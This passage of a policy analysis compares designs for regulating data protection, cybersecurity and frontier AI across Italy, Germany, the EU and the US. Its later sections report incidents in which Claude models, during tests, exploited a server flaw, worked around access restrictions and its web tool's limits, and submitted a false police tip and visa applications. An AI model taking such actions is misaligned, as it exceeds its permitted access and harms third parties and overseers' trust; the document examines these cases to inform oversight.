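| Germany | The Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy | Covers data protection and biometrics |
| Spain | A new AI supervision agency | Covers some biometric systems and border control |
| Denmark | The Agency for Digital Government | Enforces some of the bans |
| Ireland | Fifteen existing authorities, with a planned central office | One of the fifteen |
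| Italy | The National Cybersecurity Agency, alongside the digital agency | Continues to enforce data protection law |

The entries for Luxembourg and Spain come from draft laws. Germany divides the role of the data protection authorities between the federal commissioner and the states (Cornelißen, 2026, *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln*).

Italy has combined AI regulation with cybersecurity. A law passed in September 2025 divided responsibility for AI between two agencies, although Lewis and colleagues described Italy that year as an example of a country with one digital regulator. The National Cybersecurity Agency supervises AI systems, can inspect companies and impose penalties, and is the contact point with the EU. The Agency for Digital Italy promotes AI and approves the organizations that certify AI systems. Financial regulators supervise AI in their own sector, and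 a committee in the prime minister's office coordinates the two agencies.

The National Cybersecurity Agency already had two jobs that are in tension. It hosts the national team that helps organisations under attack, and it enforces the NIS2 duties on many of the same organisations. Adding AI strengthens its case for hiring scarce engineers, since people who understand attacks on software can often learn to test AI systems. But it also means that the agency a company calls for help can penalise it under two laws.

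Italy's data protection authority had asked for the AI role in 2024, citing its independence and experience. In March 2023 it became the first regulator in a Western country to block ChatGPT, and in January 2025 it blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. It can still block chatbots when personal data are involved. A chatbot company in Italy may therefore have to satisfy the cybersecurity agency about the system and the data protection authority about the data, and the two could disagree. The company does not get the single point of contact that the European Data Protection Board promised.

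### Germany's merger within one field

Germany supervises data protection through authorities in its 16 states. If a company builds an AI product that uses personal data, the authority in its state is usually responsible. The federal commissioner supervises federal bodies and only a few kinds of company, such as telecoms and postal firms. On 2 December 2026 the cabinet approved a plan to move supervision of businesses "as completely as possible" to the federal commissioner. The states would still supervise their own public bodies and non-commercial private organisations such as clubs.

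The plan does not mention AI, and the Federal Network Agency would keep its leading role under the AI Act. The reform would merge similar regulators from different regions. It can therefore show how supervision changes when many offices become one, which is part of almost any merger, but not what happens when a data protection authority takes on cybersecurity or AI.

According to Knauth's *Kabinettsbeschluss* (2026), the government argues that 16 authorities sometimes interpret the law differently, enforce it unevenly and spend a lot of effort coordinating, which burdens companies and slows innovation. Bitkom, which represents technology companies, and a group of associations for medium-sized firms have complained loudly about this. A company with offices in five states would deal with one authority and follow one interpretation.

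The state authorities answer that most companies don't have this problem. In *7 gute Gründe*, a paper arguing for regional supervision, Hesse's data protection authority (2026) points out that 99.3% of German companies are small or medium-sized and that most of them work in regional markets. A nearby official who knows the local economy may be more useful to them than a uniform answer from Bonn. The authority also argues that the duty to keep records or assess risks comes from the law, so moving the supervisor would not reduce it. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects the merger to cut paperwork, but it does not answer the complaint about inconsistency. *7 gute Gründe* responds to that complaint by maintaining that the authorities have largely avoided differences in recent years.

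A count of cases in which two states gave companies different answers would help settle this. Neither the Hessian paper nor the government's reasons, as Knauth reports them, include one.

In July 2026 the Bundesrat, the chamber of parliament that represents the state governments, approved its own alternative bill, the *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes (BDSG)* (2026).

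| | The cabinet's plan | The Bundesrat's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises a company | The federal commissioner | A state authority; connected companies in several states can ask for a single one |
| Who settles a disputed interpretation | The federal commissioner | The federal and state authorities, by majority vote |
| What happens when companies in two states use the same software | One authority checks both | The first authority's assessment binds the second, unless the software has changed significantly |
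| Extra staff | Needed, but the plan gives no number | None to speak of, according to the bill |

The bill is a detailed example of coordination that ends in a binding decision. Each state and the federal commissioner would have one vote, and the authorities would have to follow the result, but companies and citizens could not sue on the basis of it. In *Datenschutzaufsicht wirksam reformieren* (2026), the consumer federation vzbv calls for something similar, with stronger coordination and a permanent office.

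One provision lets connected companies ask for a single authority, which is normally that of the state where the company with the highest turnover has its seat. If that authority does not confirm this within a month, the authority the companies asked for takes over. An overworked authority might therefore let companies choose their own regulator by answering late.

The federal government objects that the bill may conflict with the independence of data protection authorities and with a constitutional rule against mixing federal and state administration. The first objection is plausible because a majority could force an authority to accept an interpretation it thinks is wrong. The states, in turn, call the cabinet's plan "legally untenable" and expensive, and expect a period of uncertainty while cases are transferred (Dachwitz, 2026, *Bundesregierung will Länder beim Datenschutz entmachten*).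 The government thinks it can pass the reform without the Bundesrat's consent, so the courts may have to decide. They may also have to decide what counts as commercial, for example when a sports club runs a restaurant.

Staffing may matter more than any of this. The state authorities estimate that the federal commissioner's office would have to grow from 430 posts to about 900. Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the previous commissioner, thought that between the high tens and the low hundreds of extra posts would be enough. If the states are right and parliament pays for 150 new posts, the office will get about a third of the extra staff it needs. It would then probably cut inspections on its own initiative first, because the authorities already receive so many complaints that, as Dachwitz notes, they hardly have time for such inspections.

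The government expects the states to cut posts as the federal office grows, but officials in Munich or Hamburg may not follow their jobs to Bonn. The plan allows but does not require branch offices, which would make it easier to keep these officials. Some states may shrink their authorities even without the plan. In Baden-Württemberg, the governing coalition wants to remove almost 40% of the data protection authority's posts despite a record number of complaints, according to *Baden-Württemberg* (2026) by the campaign group Digitalcourage.

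The reform would also require the commissioner's office to help people use data as well as protect them, and would put "data use" in its name. A company could reasonably ask how to use data lawfully, and good advice prevents violations. But if politicians start to judge the office by how many projects it has enabled, an official who stops one will look unhelpful. Moritz Hennemann, who became commissioner around the start of October 2026, welcomed the government's reform plans for data protection and promised supervision that was neither especially hard nor especially lax (Dachwitz, *„Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen“*, 2026).

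The cabinet still has to turn its plan into a bill. The federal and state governments agreed in 2025 to finish the reform by the end of 2027, and a spokesperson for the commissioner said the office could take over the work from 2028, Cornelißen reports.

### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have measured how any of these arrangements affected the quality of regulation. Most are too new to assess. California's first cybersecurity audits are not due until 2028, Italy's AI supervisor has held that role for little more than a year, and the EU's rules on most high-risk AI systems do not apply yet.

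The Cyberspace Administration of China has existed long enough to study, but outsiders don't know how many people it assigns to privacy or how that number has changed, so they can't tell whether one mission has displaced another. Singapore is a more promising case, because its data protection commission spent about three years as a separate body before it joined the media authority. But simply comparing the commission's figures before and after the merger would be misleading, because Singapore made companies report serious data breaches from 2021 and raised the maximum fine in 2022. Those changes would have affected the figures even without a merger.

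Political differences make it even harder to apply one country's experience to another. The CAC was never independent of the party, so its growth can't show how much independence a European data protection authority would lose in a merger. A commission chaired by Xi can settle disagreements between Chinese agencies, and no minister in a coalition government has that kind of authority. One party has governed Singapore since independence, so a regulator under a ministry there has never had to adjust to a new government with different priorities. A national agency that covers cybersecurity would also have to deal with foreign spies, which California's agency can leave to the federal government.

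Germany has the best chance of producing useful evidence, if somebody starts collecting it before 2028. The state authorities could record how long they take to close complaints, how many inspections they start themselves and how often they give conflicting answers. They would keep their work on public bodies after the merger, so researchers could compare those cases with the company cases that moved. If complaints about companies took 20% longer to close after the merger and complaints about public bodies took 5% longer, the merger would be a likely cause of the difference. The comparison would be imperfect because the state authorities would also be losing staff, but it would be better than any existing evidence on the other five places.

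## Who should oversee frontier AI

A regulator of frontier AI would have far fewer companies to supervise than a data protection regulator. If Germany's reform goes ahead, one commissioner will supervise data protection at nearly every business in the country. Zenner and Koomen, who propose an EU agency for digital law, expect the part of it that deals with general-purpose AI models and data to supervise 10 to 14 companies.

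### What sets frontier AI apart

So few companies develop frontier AI that a regulator can get to know each one well, but it also depends on their cooperation. If one of ten stops cooperating, the regulator no longer knows what a large part of the industry is doing. These companies also employ many of the specialists the regulator would like to hire.

Much of what the regulator needs to know is secret for good reason. Publishing a report on how a developer guards its model weights would help someone steal them. A data protection authority can publish its decisions so that other companies learn from them, but a frontier AI regulator would have to withhold some of the reasons for its decisions. It would also need warnings from intelligence services, which would bring it closer to ministers.

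Frontier AI changes faster than the law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules on general-purpose models. Bruegel recounts that legislators rushed to add them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Commission then proposed amending the Act before it had fully taken effect.

The worst harms would be too rare and severe for a regulator to wait and learn from them. It has to study near misses, which are hard to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's AI model, Claude, got into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of the model's activity.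 It found the fourth in August, in transcripts the search had missed, while collecting material for METR, the private testing organisation.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, so the four cases amount to about one in 120 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude itself reviewed. One person working full time would have needed nearly 90 years to review them at a minute each. A regulator can't repeat such a search by hand, but it can test the developer's method, for example by planting known cases and counting how many the search finds.

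### Who oversees it now

The EU already has something close to a specialist regulator for frontier AI, the AI Office, which has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The main dispute is whether the office belongs in the Commission, which also negotiates trade and security with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

The United States has no frontier AI regulator, but federal officials have still controlled some releases. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not require licensing, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About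 the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this as licensing in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders can't tell what standard a model has to meet.

Other federal oversight depends on companies' promises. Under an accord they signed with President Trump in September, six companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies will therefore hire the auditors before those standards are set.

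The Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported. The commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). He therefore leads an investigation of companies whose voluntary cooperation the task force wants.

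State laws set the clearest legal duties. California and New York require incident reporting, and Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

### Tariff threats and the Commission

Bruegel gives examples of the Commission yielding to American trade threats. In 2021 it suspended work on an EU digital levy. In 2024 it dropped rules favouring European control from a planned security certificate for cloud services, after the United States threatened to shut European companies out of government contracts. Zenner and Koomen add that the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after tariff threats, and that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally directed the delay of a fine against Google in early 2026.

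None of these cases involved the AI Act. In March 2026, Bruegel found no evidence that the Commission had enforced its digital laws incorrectly, though it noted that a failure to act is hard to prove. It also saw the opposite danger, that the Commission might punish foreign companies to help European ones.

Bruegel uses a simple game to explain why an independent agency might resist threats better. Suppose that enforcing a digital law gives the EU 3 points and takes 2 from the United States, while American tariffs would start a trade war that takes 5 from the EU and 4 from the United States. These numbers are invented but follow Bruegel's assumptions.

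| | United States imposes tariffs | United States does not |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU −2, US −6 | EU 3, US −2 |
| EU does not enforce | EU −5, US −4 | EU 0, US 0 |

The EU is better off enforcing whatever the United States does, and the United States is better off without tariffs either way. So the EU enforces and there is no trade war. But suppose the United States convinces the EU that it will answer any enforcement with tariffs, even if that leaves the United States worse off. The EU then stops enforcing, because its payoff would be −2 if it enforced and 0 if it didn't.

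An independent agency would take the choice of whether to enforce away from the Commission. Enforcement would go ahead even if the United States imposed tariffs. The United States would therefore have no reason to impose them, because its payoff would be −6 with tariffs and −2 without.

The argument is weaker if both sides have committed themselves, because a trade war then follows. Bruegel expects the United States to back down eventually, since it would fare worst, but a president may gain votes from a tariff that costs the country money. The EU could still give in by amending the law that the agency enforces. The agency's independence doesn't stop the threats either. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened Britain with retaliation over an Ofcom investigation of the social network X, although British ministers don't control Ofcom's investigations.

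### Three European plans

Zenner and Koomen would reform the EU's system in three steps, starting with a coordination forum in 2027. The European Data Protection Supervisor would act as its secretariat, and the Commission would chair it without a vote. Unlike the existing high-level group for the Digital Markets Act, the forum would include the cybersecurity agency ENISA. Zenner and Koomen accept that a forum without binding powers can't protect enforcement from foreign pressure, but they think it would build trust.

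Next, the EU would turn an agency that manages health and digital programmes into a Digital Enforcement Agency during the 2028–2034 budget period. It would enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and the EU's two main laws on large platforms. It would take GDPR cases only if they crossed borders and the Commission had formally found that national enforcement had failed. Cybersecurity would stay with ENISA and national authorities.

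The agency would have 450 to 500 staff, based on a ratio of ten for each company in each field of work, which comes from the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority. Nobody knows whether ten people are enough to supervise a frontier AI developer. About 350 of the posts would come from the Commission, including some it has planned but not yet filled.

Zenner and Koomen's detailed plan for this step includes a founding law and amendments to five others, because the existing agency can't enforce rules against companies. They nonetheless present the step as needing no standalone legislative proposal. The Commission would also still decide which AI models count as posing systemic risk. A foreign government could press the Commission to leave a model off the list, and if it did, the independent agency would never get the case.

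Fees from companies would help pay for the agency. The existing fee on large platforms can't exceed 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a fee with the same cap would raise nothing from an AI developer that makes a loss, even if that developer needed a lot of supervision.

Their last step would be to change the EU treaties to create independent enforcement agencies in other fields. ENISA, for example, would enforce cybersecurity law itself. All 27 member states would have to agree, so this is unlikely to happen soon.

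CERRE proposed a more complete merger in June 2026. A European agency would take over the Commission's powers under the AI Act and the platform laws. It could also take over the powers of EU networks of regulators to enforce rules against companies that operate across Europe. Each country would have its own digital regulator to handle complaints and smaller companies, and the heads of these regulators would take part in the European agency's decisions. CERRE modelled the proposal on banking supervision, in which the European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in teams with national officials.

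Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series in which this plan appeared. The plan includes a stakeholders' committee on which regulated companies would sit alongside their competitors and users. Large companies could afford to send well-prepared experts to every meeting, but consumer groups often could not. That is a reason to limit the committee to advice, but not an argument against a European agency.

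Bruegel recommends an independent agency for the EU's law on online content, but not yet for the AI Act. Officials who enforce a law learn where it fails, and Bruegel thinks the Commission needs that knowledge while it is still rewriting the AI rules. Zenner and Koomen reply that by 2028 the relevant rules will have been in force for two years. Their reply holds for the text of the law, but the models may have changed a great deal by then.

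| | Who enforces the rules on frontier models | Personal data | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenner and Koomen | A new EU agency, from the 2028-2034 budget period | National authorities, with the agency as a fallback | ENISA and national authorities |
| CERRE | A new EU agency working with national digital regulators | The agency could handle companies active across Europe | No separate arrangement |
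| Bruegel | The Commission, for now | No change | No change |

Under the AI Act, the Commission has until August 2028 to judge whether the AI Office's powers and resources are sufficient, and until August 2029 to consider whether a separate EU agency is needed. The EU's anti-money-laundering authority will start supervising companies directly seven years after the Commission proposed it. If the Commission waited for the 2029 review to propose an AI agency, and the process took as long, the agency would start supervising developers in 2036.

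### How much an EU agency may decide

EU law limits what such an agency could do. In *Meroni* (1958), the EU's highest court ruled that European institutions may delegate clearly defined executive powers to outside bodies, but not broad discretion to make policy. The court relaxed this rule in 2014, when it let the EU's securities regulator keep its emergency power to restrict short selling (betting that a price will fall). The regulator had some discretion, but the law set precise conditions for using it and courts could review its decisions. According to CERRE, a 2024 judgment about the Spanish bank Banco Popular confirmed that the test is how precisely the law defines the power.

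Bruegel sees little risk of a *Meroni* challenge under the AI Act, because the Act works like a product safety law and the enforcer mostly checks compliance with set standards. That reasoning fits a rule requiring developers to keep technical documents up to date, but it fits less well with deciding whether a developer has done enough about a systemic risk, which Bruegel itself says may involve some subjective judgement.

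Suppose an agency tests a model and finds that it gives useful help with 2% of dangerous requests about viruses. Measuring that rate is technical work, but deciding that it is too high looks like policy, because it involves weighing a small chance of a terrible outcome against the model's benefits. The Commission could solve the legal problem by setting a limit of 1% on a fixed set of questions. But developers would soon train their models on similar questions, and within a year the test might be a poor measure of the real danger. *Meroni* favours precise criteria, but these quickly become outdated in a field that changes this fast.

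### American proposals for a new agency

Members of the US Congress have proposed digital regulators several times, but Congress has not created one. Senator Michael Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act of 2022 would have set up a commission for online platforms, and a 2023 version explicitly covered AI. The Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023, by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, would have required the dominant platforms to get a licence from a new commission, which would also have dealt with privacy and competition. The same year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license the developers of advanced AI.

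A licence helps with rare and severe harms because the regulator can act before a release. But an expensive licensing process also protects existing licence holders from new competitors. R Street's objection that one agency can't understand every use of AI is stronger against a licence for all AI software than against one for a dozen frontier developers.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise AI systems already in use.

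Apart from the ban, putting a department in charge carries a risk. The president appoints and can dismiss its head, so a president who disliked the law could appoint someone who barely enforced it. But a department would have easier access to secret intelligence than an independent commission, and a president could act through it quickly in an emergency. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but any such bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

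### Four designs, function by function

Most of these proposals resemble one of four designs. A government could make one agency responsible for data protection, cybersecurity and AI. It could create a specialist regulator for frontier AI alone, or leave the work to existing regulators that meet in a forum. Or it could set up a technical institute that tests models and investigates incidents for separate enforcers but cannot fine anyone itself.

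| Function | One agency for all three fields | Specialist frontier AI regulator | Existing regulators with a forum | Technical institute with separate enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | One strong team, if other work doesn't take its engineers | One strong team | Several weak teams | One strong team, which the enforcers have to share |
| Incident intake | One address, but it can fine the sender | One address, but it can fine the sender | Several addresses | One address that can't fine the sender |
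| Security of model weights | Security and AI staff can share files | Needs help from the cybersecurity agency | The cybersecurity agency helps, but may not know what the weights can do | The institute can test the defences; an enforcer must order repairs |
| Personal data | At risk if a minister directs any part of the agency | Stays with the data protection authority | Stays with the data protection authority | Stays with the data protection authority |
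| Enforcement | One order, with disputes hidden inside the agency | One order about the model, possibly others about data | Orders may conflict or never come | Depends on whether enforcers can judge the institute's advice |
| Promotion of the industry | Must go elsewhere | Must go elsewhere | Some of the regulators may already do it | Must go elsewhere |

The case for a single testing team rests on direct evidence about AI. The pay gap and the small number of evaluators are well documented, and dividing 36 people among several regulators would leave each with a handful. The claim that the team would do better work inside an institute than a regulator is only an inference. Engineers at an institute would not have to handle complaints, but those at a regulator could make sure that somebody acted on their results.

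The view that an institute would hear about more incidents is based on an analogy with aviation and cyberattacks. The analogy may not hold for frontier AI, because a dozen famous companies under constant scrutiny have different incentives from thousands of pilots. Anthropic published its October report while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, so the threat of enforcement doesn't silence every company, but nobody can count the incidents that companies didn't disclose.

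Judging by their wording, the laws may not require anyone to promptly report a theft of model weights to an AI regulator if the theft has hurt nobody. Merging agencies would not change that, but a government could add this duty under any of the four designs. No government has published a record of how it handled such a theft, so the choice of who should receive the report has to rest on argument rather than on past cases.

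The judgement on personal data doesn't carry over to the United States because it is based on EU law, which requires an independent data protection authority. The best evidence on enforcement comes from American banking, where examiners with different priorities rated the same banks differently. This evidence applies to AI only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly close because both kinds of supervisor have to judge how well a company manages its risks.

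The argument for keeping promotion out of the regulator rests on an analogy with nuclear power and oil drilling, where the results were mixed. But the conflict between regulating AI and promoting it is easy to see. In October the White House task force demanded that companies report incidents immediately, and in the same statement promised that America would lead the world in the technology.

### Twenty visa applications and a false tip

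The task force made that statement after Anthropic had told it about several incidents involving government and other systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which the company published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real websites during tests and internal work:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
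- submitting sensitive forms when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool

The first is a cybersecurity problem. The third could involve personal data, depending on what Claude reached. The false forms, the part that made the news, don't fit well under either cybersecurity or data protection.

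| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | An Anthropic test model submits a visa application on the US State Department's website |
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 submits a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three of the break-ins during security tests |
| 4 August | The UK AI Security Institute reports unsanctioned actions in its own tests |
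| August | The Anthropic test model submits 19 more visa applications |
| Late September | Anthropic discovers these incidents |
| 7 to 9 October | Anthropic tells the police, then the State Department and the White House, and publishes its report |

Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of Claude's false tip only when Anthropic told them 81 days later, and then found it in their records, marked as spam. Curi and colleagues report that the State Department had not processed any of the visa applications.

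Anthropic judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". That seems right about the results, but the spam label on the police website kept the tip from reaching detectives, and another website might have passed it on.

The false tip probably didn't have to be reported under the main AI laws. It didn't kill or injure anyone, so it falls outside the parts of California's definition that depend on physical harm and would be hard to call a serious incident under the EU's AI Act. New York's law had not taken effect. The White House task force declared that such reports are "not optional", but Curi and colleagues point out that it named no penalties or way to enforce this.

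Each of the four designs would have handled the report differently:

| Design | Who learns of it | Who could act | What could be missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agency for all three fields | Its AI, security and privacy staff, from one report | The agency, on all four kinds of action | A false tip that did no damage may sit in a queue with thousands of complaints |
| Specialist frontier AI regulator | Its staff, who may recognise the pattern from earlier incidents | The regulator, on how developers run their tests | The flawed server; smaller models outside its remit |
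| Existing regulators with a forum | Whichever agencies Anthropic tells | Each agency within its own law | The connection between the visa forms and the false tip |
| Technical institute with separate enforcers | The institute, which can study the transcripts | An enforcer, if one has a suitable power | Incidents that the institute causes itself |

If the law limited the specialist regulator's remit to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, it might leave out smaller models from frontier developers, such as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Defining the remit by company would avoid this.

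The difficulty with a forum is its membership, because a city police department and a visa office are not digital regulators and would not attend. The police would know about one spam message and the State Department about 20 fake applications, and the two agencies might never compare them. The Federal Trade Commission could investigate, but its main power concerns unfair or deceptive business practices, and it would have to explain why a false murder tip is such a practice.

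A technical institute that runs dangerous tests can cause an incident, and someone else should then investigate it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with the usual safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own report and no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. In this case, the investigations came from Anthropic, which built the model, and the institute, which ran the test.

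By 4 August, both Anthropic and the British institute had disclosed incidents in which models with internet access did things they should not have done during tests. A regulator with authority over all developers could have ordered them that week to cut off live internet access during tests unless they could show they needed it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic took a similar step for its own evaluations only in October. An order in early August might have prevented some of the 19 visa applications that month. A specialist regulator or a single agency could have issued the order, while an institute could only have recommended it and a forum would have needed a member with the power to act.

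But none of the four designs would have caught the false tip in July, because all of them rely on the developer to find the incident. A government could require developers to log every form their models submit to a real website, and let outside testers check a sample. Anthropic found the fourth break-in only because it was gathering transcripts for an outside organisation. This is one case, but it is direct evidence that preparing for outside scrutiny can reveal incidents that a developer's own search missed.
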